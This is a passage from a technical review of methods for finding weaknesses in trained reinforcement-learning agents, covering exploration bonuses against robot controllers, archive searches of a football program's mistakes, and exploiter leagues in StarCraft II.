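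The differences were larger in nine tasks where the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal. Here a score near 1 means the robot nearly always succeeds, and a score near zero or below means it nearly always fails. The last column gives the strongest attack with bias reduction, whichever bonus it used.

| Task | No bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Best with bias reduction |
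|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Walker | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid, moving forward | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
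| Ant in four rooms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.10 |

No bonus was best on every task. Policy coverage had the best average, 0.28, compared with 0.40 without a bonus, so it is a sensible first choice. Training one exploiter with each bonus and keeping the strongest for each task would have lowered the average to 0.11. Only the risk bonus produced a strong attack against Walker, but it was useless against HalfCheetah. Zheng and colleagues recommend trying each bonus separately, because combined bonuses may interfere with each other.

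This is good evidence for a population whose members have different bonuses. However, the four bonuses had four training runs per task, and the study doesn't compare them with four runs of the attack without a bonus. In tasks where an exploiter must find a rare trick by chance, extra seeds might have reduced the difference.

Bias reduction gave mixed results. In the four-room task it turned the risk bonus from a weak attack (0.74) into the strongest one (0.22). Against Walker it ruined the risk attack, which without bias reduction had left the robot with almost no reward. Perhaps a few chance dips in success reduced the weight of the bonus before the exploiter had found the attack.

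### Exploring the target's situations

Zheng and colleagues also tested policy coverage, with bias reduction, in two games between simulated humanoids. In the runner-and-blocker game described in the first section, it raised the exploiter's win rate from 60 to 84 percent. In a penalty shootout with the exploiter as goalkeeper, it raised the rate from 47 to 57 percent.

In these games, the novelty bonus can reward new situations for the exploiter, the target or both. Rewarding only the target's new situations worked well, but when the bonus covered only the exploiter's, the win rate in the blocking game fell back to about 60 percent. An exploiter can move in many new ways without affecting its opponent, so novelty seems to help when it puts the target in an unfamiliar situation.

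The bonus also changed how the exploiter won. The blocker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground, as it had done without the bonus and in Gleave and colleagues' original experiment. Interception may reveal less about the runner, since any competent blocker would try it. Gleave and colleagues had already reached an 86 percent win rate without a bonus by keeping the best of five seeds. The two studies' targets and training budgets may differ, but a few more seeds might have raised the win rate as much as the bonus did.

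### The learning algorithm can matter more

Newer tests suggest that even the strongest of these attacks may be far from the worst case. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the worst of three attacks cut the average reward of agents trained with WocaR alone from 5,666 to −89 in one task, from 3,317 to 596 in another and from 6,403 to 185 in a third. These agents were trained separately from Zheng and colleagues' robots, so the results don't tighten the bounds for those robots, but they do show that training with WocaR doesn't guarantee protection against much larger losses.

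*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) shows that an exploiter's strength can depend heavily on the algorithm that trains it. It compares SA-RL attackers trained with PPO, the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues used, with attackers trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience. A defended Walker agent that earned 4,323 with no attack still earned 4,101 against the PPO-trained attacker, but only 293 against the SAC-trained one. For Hopper, the PPO-trained attacker was stronger. The agent earned 1,528 against it and 3,686 against the SAC-trained attacker, slightly more than with no attack.

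The paper summarises each agent by its worst score across all the attacks, which is the same as keeping the best of K exploiters. If only one of the algorithms had been used, one of these two agents would have looked almost immune. The gap is much larger than most of those between Zheng and colleagues' bonuses on similar robots.

Changing the goal doesn't produce a reliably stronger attack either. *RAT* (2024) trains attackers to push an agent towards a behaviour the attacker has chosen, and compares them with two standard attacks by how much reward the agent still earns. Against one hardened robot-arm agent, RAT was the strongest of the three, and the agent earned 477. Against another it was the weakest, and the agent earned 774, compared with about 520 under the other two attacks.

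### Populations that push apart

All the exploiters described so far were trained separately. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes RePPO, which trains a population together and rewards its members for behaving differently from one another.

They also measured how much behaviour varies when only the seed changes. They trained 32 policies at a time to control simulated robots, each with a different seed, and recorded how much time each foot spent on the ground. They then computed the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours in a group. Across four kinds of robot, the groups of 32 scored between 1.04 and 1.28, so by this measure the policies in each group had all learned nearly the same gait. This gives some support to Shi and colleagues' doubts about seeds, although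 these policies were learning to walk, not to attack.

RePPO starts from a score for the whole population,

Σ f_i − Σ √(f_i × f_j) × exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖² / ℓ²)

where f_i is how well policy i performs and b_i describes its behaviour. The second sum runs over every pair of policies, and ℓ sets how close two behaviours must be to count as similar. If two policies each perform at 1 and behave identically, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, no more than for one of them. If their behaviour is very different, the penalty almost disappears and the total is close to 2.

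In training, each policy gets its ordinary reward plus an extra one for moving away from similar policies that perform well. The exact formula would sometimes reward a policy for performing worse, since that reduces the penalty for overlap. In tests with a humanoid robot, using the exact formula made training collapse every time. RePPO therefore keeps the ordinary reward at full weight and limits the size of the extra one.

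RePPO raised the Vendi Scores to between 1.8 and 6.4 but lowered average performance, by more than half for HalfCheetah. The best RePPO policy was slightly worse than the best of the 32 independent policies for three robots and slightly better for the fourth. If exploiters behaved the same way, RePPO would find more weaknesses without raising the bound.

The Atari game Seaquest was an exception. All the independently trained policies steered their submarine along the sea floor. RePPO pushed some of its policies into shallower water, and in four of five populations the best one stayed just below the surface, where it outscored every independent policy. The best score averaged 3,382 with RePPO and 1,907 without. The pressure to be different helped the population escape a local optimum, as a good exploration bonus would.

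Hedayatian and colleagues don't report using RePPO to train exploiters against a trained agent. Their closest experiment uses the Atari game Boxing, where the opponent is built into the game. The independent policies all fought from about the same distance, while some of RePPO's moved in closer. The best score hardly changed, at 98 compared with 96.

Using RePPO for exploiters would mean replacing the task reward with the harm to the target and choosing which aspects of an attack should differ. That choice affects whether the exploiters find different faults. When Hedayatian and colleagues used RePPO to train language models on mathematics problems, they measured features such as the use of Python code and lists. The models developed distinct writing styles but mostly solved the problems in the same way. Robot exploiters that differed only in which way they made the target fall could likewise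 all be exploiting one fault.

The description of behaviour can come from a single moment, which would suit a failure such as a fall. In a simulated moon landing, RePPO measured only where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was descending, and the Vendi Score still rose from about 1 to 2. However, a population of 32 can hold only a limited number of kinds of failure, and Hedayatian and colleagues recommend archives for exhaustive coverage. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses an archive to collect situations that cause robots following spoken or written instructions to fail.

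## Simulated football: an archive of situations where the target errs

An archive can hold thousands of entries, far more than a population of 32 exploiters, and can be filled without any training. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, built one to test TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. They searched for positions on the pitch from which another program, usually a weaker one, would have done better than TiZero.

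### Quality-diversity search

Ordinary optimisation looks for the single best solution. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that differ from one another, each as good as possible for its kind. A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It sorts solutions into a grid of cells by features that the user picks, and the search runs as follows:

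1. Generate some random solutions, score them and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick a stored solution at random and make a copy with small random changes, called a mutation.
3. Score the copy and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Because a solution competes only within its own cell, a mediocre solution of a rare kind can survive. Mutating it may also produce a solution that falls in another cell and does well there.

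The mutations are undirected, and *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this can make the search slow when a solution consists of many numbers, as a neural network does. A football starting position, however, needs only 42 numbers, two coordinates each for 20 outfield players and the ball.

### Searching for TiZero's mistakes

Google Research Football is a simulated eleven-a-side game. TiZero controls a team's ten outfield players, and the game's software controls the goalkeepers. TiZero trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beat earlier learned programs by a wide margin.

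In Samvelyan and colleagues' method, MADRID, the solutions are starting positions, called levels. Each level belongs to one of 160 cells on the pitch, depending on where the ball is. The archive has a further dimension for the reference policy, the player that MADRID compares with TiZero. The 51 reference policies are 48 copies of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game, so the archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 places.

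A mutation adds Gaussian noise, meaning random shifts drawn from a bell curve, to the positions of the players and the ball. Play then continues until somebody scores or 128 steps have passed, whereas a full match lasts 3,000 steps. The level's score is TiZero's estimated regret:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody does. The simulator is partly random, so MADRID averages the result over four repetitions. In the first term the reference policy plays against TiZero, and in the second TiZero plays both sides. The difference is what the first team would gain by replacing TiZero with the reference policy.

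MADRID trains no exploiters, but it still needs a lot of compute. A run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days on one GPU. The paper describes three runs for each reference policy, which would come to about 1,300 GPU-days in total.

### One cell, worked through

Suppose a reference policy plays four repetitions from one position in the archive. It scores in three and nobody scores in the fourth, so its average is 0.75. When TiZero plays both sides from the same position, the first team scores once and the other three repetitions have no goals, for an average of 0.25. The archive's entry for that cell and reference policy then has a regret of 0.5, the difference between the two averages.

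The search now moves the players and the ball slightly, but the ball stays in the same cell. From the new position, the reference policy scores in all four runs. TiZero, playing both sides, concedes once, and nobody scores in the other three runs. The estimated regret is 1 − (−0.25) = 1.25, so the new level replaces the old one. If the ball had crossed into the next cell, the new level would have competed with that cell's entry instead.

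Samvelyan and colleagues found one level with an estimated regret of 1.75, out of a maximum of 2. With four repetitions, this means that either the reference policy scored every time and TiZero conceded three times against itself, or the reference policy scored three times and TiZero conceded all four times.

Suppose 1.25 is the highest regret in the cell for any of the 51 reference policies. If the estimate is accurate, it is a lower bound on TiZero's regret from that entry's starting position, because the best possible player would do at least as well as the reference policy. The other 50 entries have their own starting positions, so the figure gives no information about them.

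Regret compares the best opponent's result with TiZero's result against itself, whereas exploitability compares it with the result of perfect play. High regret can therefore mean that TiZero defends badly against the reference policy, or that it attacks badly from a position where the reference policy would score. NashConv, the sum of the exploitabilities in the two seats, covers both kinds of mistake. It compares the best opponent's result with TiZero's result against its toughest opponent. Since that result can't be better than TiZero's result against itself, true regret is never larger than NashConv from the same position.

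Regret estimates from four repetitions can be far off by chance, though. If the reference policy and TiZero each score half the time on a level and never concede, the true regret is zero, but the estimate will be 0.5 or higher about 14 percent of the time. A search that tried ten such levels in a cell would store such a false alarm about four times in five. This is the winner's curse again, and the paper doesn't describe replaying the finished archive to correct for it.

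### What the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first generated random levels and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is better than the reference policies from most random positions. The second also generated random levels but stored the best in an archive. It matched MADRID early on and then fell behind. This second comparison is the fairer test, because both archives tend to keep levels whose regret was overestimated by chance. It suggests that mutating good levels helps.

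*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero in about 90 percent of the levels that MADRID produced. The reference policies scored about 70 percent of the time. The search selected these levels because TiZero did badly in them, so the figures don't mean that TiZero errs in 90 percent of all positions.

The researchers watched the levels with the highest regret and named 11 weaknesses. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. It sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. Near the opponent's goal, it hesitated, shot from narrow angles, or failed to pass to a better-placed teammate. It also struggled to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball.

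The list may contain fewer than eleven separate faults. TiZero's players sprint all the time, and Samvelyan and colleagues connect this both to the trouble with slow opponents and to missed shots, so training TiZero to slow down might fix both. They leave such retraining to future work, so there are no retraining results to settle how many of the faults are separate.

The choice of reference policy affected what the search found. Later copies of TiZero generally exposed higher regret than earlier ones, and the three bots exposed about as much as copies from the middle of training. But the bots passed to well-placed teammates and shot without hesitating, which made it easy to see when TiZero failed to do the same. Copies of TiZero from a single training run may share habits that a much weaker player doesn't have.

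Earlier experiments in Samvelyan's thesis also support searching over positions and opponents together. In a laser-tag game and a racing game, the environment with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret did not make the worst combination for the agent.

### From a position back to the kickoff

MADRID's search changes only the starting position and keeps all 51 reference policies fixed. It can show that TiZero plays badly from a position, but not that any opponent could bring that position about. A large regret from such a position doesn't by itself bound TiZero's exploitability in a match that starts from kickoff.

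One could get such a bound by building a switching exploiter that copies TiZero from kickoff and follows the reference policy once a suitable position comes up. If a position with a regret of 1 came up in one match out of 50, the gain would be about 0.02 goals a match. A player that could steer the match towards that position might gain more, as long as the steering didn't worsen its goal difference too much in the rest of the match.

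Some of the archived positions may never arise in a match. The search begins by scattering the players at random, and the score doesn't reward realistic positions. An opponent controls its own ten players and has some influence over the ball, but it can't place TiZero's players. Random scattering also leaves many players offside, so TiZero may make far fewer offside passes in a normal match. The archive is therefore more useful as a source of test cases for developers than as a measure of how badly TiZero could lose.

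### Ice hockey from the centre line

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, looked for a variety of weaknesses without starting the exploiter close to them. Their target was the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the video game EA Sports NHL 26. Each exploiter controlled one forward, started near the centre line and had to skate into a scoring position itself, so any weakness it found could be reached in that one-against-one game. A full match would add defenders.

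The researchers first trained 20 exploiters that differed only in their random seed. Nine learned to score with a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 with a backhand from the right.

The researchers' own method, RAID, trains exploiters one after another. After each run, it records the exploiter's average shooting position and most common type of shot. Later exploiters earn nothing for goals scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. Ten exploiters trained this way found both of the earlier strategies and eight more, in 14 hours on a single PC. Human testers had already found six of the strategies when the researchers first showed RAID's results to the game's developers.

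This is strong evidence that diversity pressure can find weaknesses that extra seeds miss. It doesn't show that the bound is tighter, because RAID stops training an exploiter once it reaches a 90 percent chance of scoring and then pushes the next one away from what worked. New methods also became rarer as the search went on. When Fuchs and colleagues continued one search to 30 exploiters, 19 scored often enough to count, but only three of the last 11 did.

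RAID is less useful for checking repairs. Two searches with different seeds found mostly similar strategies, but each missed some that the other found. If a search after a repair doesn't find the old exploit, the repair may have worked or the search may have missed it. Fuchs and colleagues recommend that a human tester try the old exploit.

### Who decides what counts as different?

In both RAID and MADRID, the number of weaknesses counted depends on the chosen features. RAID's 2-metre rule counts two backhands taken 3 metres apart as different weaknesses, even if the goalkeeper makes the same mistake both times. In MADRID, the ball's position doesn't distinguish an offside pass from an own goal.

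Features chosen in advance can also miss unexpected strategies. Some of the hockey exploiters learned to score without shooting, and the first version of RAID missed them because it recorded a strategy only when the exploiter shot. Another exploiter shot from two different places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around their average location, so later exploiters could still earn rewards for repeating those shots.

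Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the features that define an archive's cells matter. They searched for starting situations that made three trained agents fail: a two-legged walker, a spacecraft landing on the moon and a taxi on a grid. Their cells recorded what the agent did, such as where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling, whereas MADRID's record only where play starts.

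They compared MAP-Elites with Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores the score, and with MDPFuzz, a tester designed for trained agents. They ran 5,000 tests with each method and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing did.

| Agent | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
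| Spacecraft | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. For the spacecraft, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more cells with failures than random testing did, and Novelty Search filled 138 percent more. For the walker and the taxi, the number of such cells didn't differ significantly.

Even the spacecraft result depends on what one measures. The failed landings touched down in many different places, but their final states were up to 30 percent closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft was landing in various spots and then sliding into the same edge of the terrain, so the landings may count as a single failure if they are classified by the crash rather than by first contact with the ground.

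The researchers tried four sets of features for the walker. MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 percent more failures than random testing with every set, while Novelty Search ranged from about 20 percent fewer than random testing to 90 percent more. So the objection is partly right, especially about a search that rewards novelty alone. All four sets came from people who knew the task, and arbitrary features might have done worse.

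Another approach is to group the failures after the search. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended INDAGO, a tester that looks for likely failures, to also favour starting situations unlike those it has already selected. They then ran the tests and grouped the failures by the path the agent took. For a parking agent, the extended version found a median of 10 failures in 7 groups, compared with INDAGO's 14.5 failures in 5 groups. For a self-driving car it found 5.5 groups instead of 3, and for a humanoid robot both versions found one group.

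The parking result shows how a search can find fewer failures but more kinds of failure. Grouping the failures afterwards also avoids rewarding the search merely for filling cells drawn in advance. Grouping still requires human judgment, since Bartlett and colleagues had to choose which part of the behaviour to compare and how readily to split a group in two. For the humanoid, they tracked only vertical movement, which could make quite different falls look alike.

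### Searching both sides

MADRID varies the starting position but keeps the players fixed. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) introduced GAME, which searches for varied players on both sides of a contest. It freezes a set of players on one side and uses a form of MAP-Elites to find varied opponents for each. It then freezes a selection of those opponents, switches sides and repeats.

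In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) tested how GAME should choose the players to freeze. They used a chase between a cat and a mouse, a chase with two pursuers and two evaders, and Pong. Each search ran for ten generations and froze 50 players at a time.

The original method groups players by behaviour. An image model turns a picture of each match into a list of numbers, so nobody has to pick the features by hand. But choosing players this way worked no better than choosing them at random, so automatic features can be as unhelpful as badly chosen human ones.

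A method based on results did better. It plays each candidate against the previous set of opponents and ranks those opponents by how hard they are for the candidate to beat. Two candidates count as different if they struggle against different opponents, even if their games look alike.

In the cat-and-mouse game, a score above 0.5 means the cat catches the mouse. For every mouse in the final tournament, a typical set of 50 cats chosen by ranking included one that scored at least 0.81. With sets chosen by behaviour, the figure was 0.47, so at least one mouse escaped all 50 cats. The most robust single cat in a typical ranking set scored 0.40 against its worst opponent. No single cat in that set could therefore catch every mouse, but the set could if someone knew which cat to send against each one. A single well-chosen cat would be enough against one frozen mouse.

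Wide coverage was a poor guide to finding these counters. In the game with two pursuers, randomly chosen sets covered slightly more kinds of challenge than sets chosen by ranking (55 percent versus 52 percent). But the random sets' best answer to the hardest opponent scored 0.49, just short of a win, while the ranking sets' best answer scored 0.58.

Anne and colleagues also counted the fewest opponents needed to beat every member of a set at least once. In all three games, three or fewer were typically enough to beat a set of 50, so players that looked varied had largely overlapping weaknesses.

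The same idea could make MADRID's archive easier to interpret. Samvelyan and colleagues could play all 51 reference policies from each of the 8,160 stored positions and group the positions by which policies do well there. Playing each policy four times from each position would take about 1.7 million short episodes. Positions that favour the same policies might still involve different mistakes, but the grouping would no longer depend on where the ball was.

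## StarCraft II leagues: exploiters with different roles and starting points

Most of the exploiters described so far trained against a frozen target. In a league, the target keeps learning, partly by playing the exploiters, and saved copies of every agent join a growing pool of opponents. Some exploiters attack one agent while others attack the whole pool, and they may start from different models. Researchers built the best-known leagues for the video game StarCraft II between 2019 and 2023. These results are no longer recent, but *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still covers the first league, AlphaStar's.

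In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and they see only what their own units can see. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Strategies often beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against its latest self can cycle through strategies without improving, because it loses the ability to beat those it no longer faces.

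### Three roles in AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind trained AlphaStar. Every agent began as a model that imitated people, trained on 971,000 recorded games. This model already played better than 84 percent of ranked human players. Twelve agents then trained for 44 days and left almost 900 saved copies in the pool. They had three roles:

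- Main agents (one per race) are the ones the researchers want to keep. They play themselves and the whole pool, and they never reset.
- Main exploiters (one per race) play the current main agents. When one beats all three in more than 70 percent of games, or runs out of time, a copy joins the pool and the exploiter starts again from the imitation model.
- League exploiters (two per race) play the whole pool, looking for a strategy that nobody in it can beat. A copy joins the pool after winning more than 70 percent of games against every player, or when time runs out. The exploiter then has a 25 percent chance of starting again.

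The exploiters are reset to make their attacks more varied. An exploiter that trains for weeks may keep refining one attack, as several of the Go exploiters did, while one that starts again may find another. It restarts from the imitation model, so it doesn't have to relearn the game. If a main exploiter wins less than 20 percent of games against the current main agents, it can also practise against their earlier copies. This reduces the risk that it never wins a game to learn from, as may have happened in chess.

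As an example of what main agents learn this way, Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, showed Rock Paper Shotgun a sample match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters.

### Choosing the hardest opponents

A successful exploit may be one strategy among hundreds in the pool. If the main agent picked opponents at random, it would rarely meet that strategy and could afford to ignore it. AlphaStar's agents therefore choose difficult opponents more often. Agent A faces opponent B with probability

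f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over every available opponent C. The usual choice of f is (1 − x)^p, and a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents.

If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games against them. Main exploiters practising on earlier copies use x(1 − x) instead, which favours evenly matched opponents and gives 18, 50 and 32 percent for the same win rates.

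### What the exploiters added

To see what each role contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map, with only Protoss agents. They measured the main agents' Elo rating, which rises as an agent wins more games against a set of test opponents. They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is one league's win rate against another when each is represented by the mixture of its agents that is hardest for the other to beat.

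| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both measures improved with each added role, but neither directly measures how exploitable the main agents are. The rating is a kind of average, and its test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full-scale run, which may have favoured main agents that had trained with league exploiters. The population score includes the exploiters. Adding an agent to a finished league cannot lower this score, because the mixture can exclude the new agent, so part of the rise may come from having more strategies to choose from.

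Vinyals and colleagues reported the main agents' lowest win rates against past versions in a separate test, which compared ways to choose opponents and included no exploiters. Agents that played only their latest selves reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by agents that also played difficult past opponents. But their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46 percent over training, compared with 71 percent for the second group. An agent can therefore rate about as well as another but have forgotten how to beat some of its old opponents.

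A single rating is especially misleading for exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the full league's Protoss agents. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, while only about 200 involved main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Many exploiters had evidently found specialised strategies that beat some opponents and lost badly to others.

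### Robust agents or weak exploiters?

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust, and noted that the main agents also did better against test agents trained to follow particular human strategies.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league and saw its exploiters weaken in the same way. They suggest a less favorable explanation, which is that an exploiter searching freely through every possible strategy has too little chance of finding a weakness in a strong main agent.

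AlphaStar's final version rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players, but Huang and colleagues found games in which top-ranked human players beat it easily with unusual strategies. These included the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base early in the game. One of DeepMind's test agents had used a cannon rush, so testing against a single agent that uses a strategy isn't enough to rule out a weakness to it.

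AlphaStar's online matches were also a poor test of exploitability, because it played under anonymous accounts and opponents couldn't study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues say the matches did not measure how it would do against players who could study it this way.

### Eight exploiters with different starting points

Resets are a problem if an exploiter needs a long time to catch up. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe this in *TStarBot-X*. Their league at Tencent processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate, so an exploiter would have needed more than ten days between resets to train for as many steps as AlphaStar's. With fewer steps, it could hardly catch up with the main agent, which was never reset.

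Their first league copied AlphaStar's roles, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of unit.

Han and colleagues then changed where the exploiters started. They fine-tuned the imitation model separately on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or tactic, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Six exploiters each started from one of the resulting models, and a penalty kept each exploiter close to its starting model. Two more started from the original imitation model. Seven of the eight attacked the main agent, and the other attacked the whole league.

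They also replaced most resets with inheritance. When an exploiter finished a training period, it continued from the earlier version of itself with the win rate closest to 50 percent against the main agent, considering only versions that won between 20 and 50 percent of games and had no successor yet. If there were none, it went back to its starting model. Continuing from the strongest version had caused trouble in trials, because several powerful exploiters with nearly the same strategy could enter the pool in quick succession and disrupt the main agent's training.

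The main run lasted 57 days and saved 583 agents: 124 main agents, 452 exploiters and the seven starting models. Unlike AlphaStar's, these exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against every saved agent except a few of the newest exploiters. The older exploits had mostly stopped working, but the main agent still had weaknesses.

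Han and colleagues also compared this design with their copy of AlphaStar's league in week-long runs on the same hardware. The copy divided 64 graphics processors among four exploiters, while the new league divided them among eight. The new league's overall score was only slightly higher, but its main agents did clearly better and its exploiters used many more kinds of unit. This is some of the best evidence for spending a fixed budget on more exploiters, though the starting models and reset rules also differed. It is also evidence about training stronger main agents, and a league that does this hasn't necessarily found the worst weakness of any one version.

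Another change, keeping each agent close to its previous saved copy during the first four minutes of a game, made learning steadier and raised the scores much more. As with the robot attackers trained by different algorithms, the learning method mattered at least as much as the variety of agents.

### Telling exploiters which strategy to try

Huang and colleagues' league, ROA-Star, gives most of its exploiters a target strategy. Each strategy comes from a recorded human game and consists mainly of a build order, the first 20 buildings and units the player made. AlphaStar's main agents sometimes trained with such targets, but its exploiters didn't.

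ROA-Star has two new kinds of exploiter. Exploitative exploiters take a build order that already works well for the main agent, start as a copy of that agent and try to execute the build order better than it does. They look for mistakes in how the main agent handles its units. Explorative exploiters take a build order that the main agent follows poorly and start from the imitation model. They look for strategies that the main agent has rarely faced. Each exploiter keeps the same build order until its next reset, so that it has time to learn it well.

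AlphaStar's reward for following a build order measures how different the finished build order is from the target. When the target is unfamiliar, an exploiter could score well by making the common units and leaving out the few that the strategy depends on. Explorative exploiters therefore earn points for each correct item only until their first mistake.

Huang and colleagues trained several versions of the league for five days, then played their main agents against one another and recorded each agent's worst win rate. The worst win rate was 6 percent with AlphaStar's exploiters, 12 percent when exploiters received build orders at random, and 21 percent with the two new kinds of exploiter. Adding a network that predicts the opponent's hidden strategy and a reward for scouting raised it to 50 percent. Choosing strategies deliberately helped more than choosing them at random, but much of the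 improvement came from making the main agent better at noticing what its opponent was doing.

A longer comparison, with ten days of training, shows how much variation an average can hide. Each main agent played 100 games against every saved agent from both leagues.

| Main agent | Average win rate | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70 percent of its games overall, but one opponent beat it almost every time, so its exploitability is close to the maximum of 50 points. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any opponent was 44 percent, which isn't firm evidence that any opponent would beat it more than half the time. The standard error over 100 games is about 5 points, and the lowest of many such results tends to fall below the true win rate by chance.

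Three professional players also tested the final version of ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days. Each played 20 games against it and was encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led all three after five games but finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. The two players who tied must have won at least 8 of their last 15 games. The sample is small, but a best-of-five match would not have shown this change.

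### One faster exploiter instead

The same compute could go into making one kind of exploiter learn faster. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, do this by using the target's own estimate of how well it is doing. An exploiter normally learns only at the end of a game whether its moves worked. The Minimax Exploiter also gets a small signal after each move:

reward = R − α × γ × max Q_target

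Here R is the ordinary reward from the game, and max Q_target is the target's estimate of its future reward from the new situation if it takes its highest-rated action. The constant α sets the strength of the signal, and γ is the discount factor. The last term is zero when the game ends. The exploiter thus gets more reward for reaching situations where the target's estimate is low.

Bairamian and colleagues tested this in For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a small league of main agents and main exploiters, leaving out league exploiters to save compute. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85 percent of duels against its frozen target. In 100 hours, the league produced 16 finished Minimax Exploiters, compared with 13 ordinary ones. In shorter runs, the main agent trained with Minimax Exploiters won between 66 and 80 percent of duels against main agents trained with three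 other kinds of exploiter.

The researchers didn't compare one fast exploiter with several varied ones, so it's unknown which is the better use of compute. The method may also be poor at finding the most surprising weaknesses. KataGo overrated its chances until just before it lost its ring of stones, so a signal based on its estimates would have discouraged an exploiter from setting up that attack. The signal can mislead even in a game as simple as Connect 4. Against an opponent whose estimates looked only three moves ahead, an agent that learned from those estimates alone, ignoring later rewards, lost most of its games. Mixing in a weak signal, with α at 0.01, still made learning faster.

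The bound is still valid with the extra signal, as long as the final score counts only wins and losses. The exploiter needs the target's value estimates during training but not when it plays.

### Why a league's win rates are not a clean bound

Leagues record their results in a matrix, with a win rate for each pair of agents. AlphaStar's coordinator updated its matrix throughout training and used it to choose opponents and to decide when exploiters should enter the pool. If a researcher freezes one main agent and plays every saved exploiter against it, the highest true win rate does give a valid lower bound on that agent's exploitability. Several things make the bound loose or hard to read:

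- The main agent has already practised against the exploiters in the pool, so they are the opponents it is best prepared for.
- Each exploiter trained against earlier versions of the main agent, or against the whole pool. None had a long run against the final version.
- An AlphaStar main exploiter that reached the 70 percent mark went back to the imitation model, even if more training would have won it more games.
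- An exploiter can enter the pool because its time ran out, so a place in the pool doesn't mean that it found an exploit.

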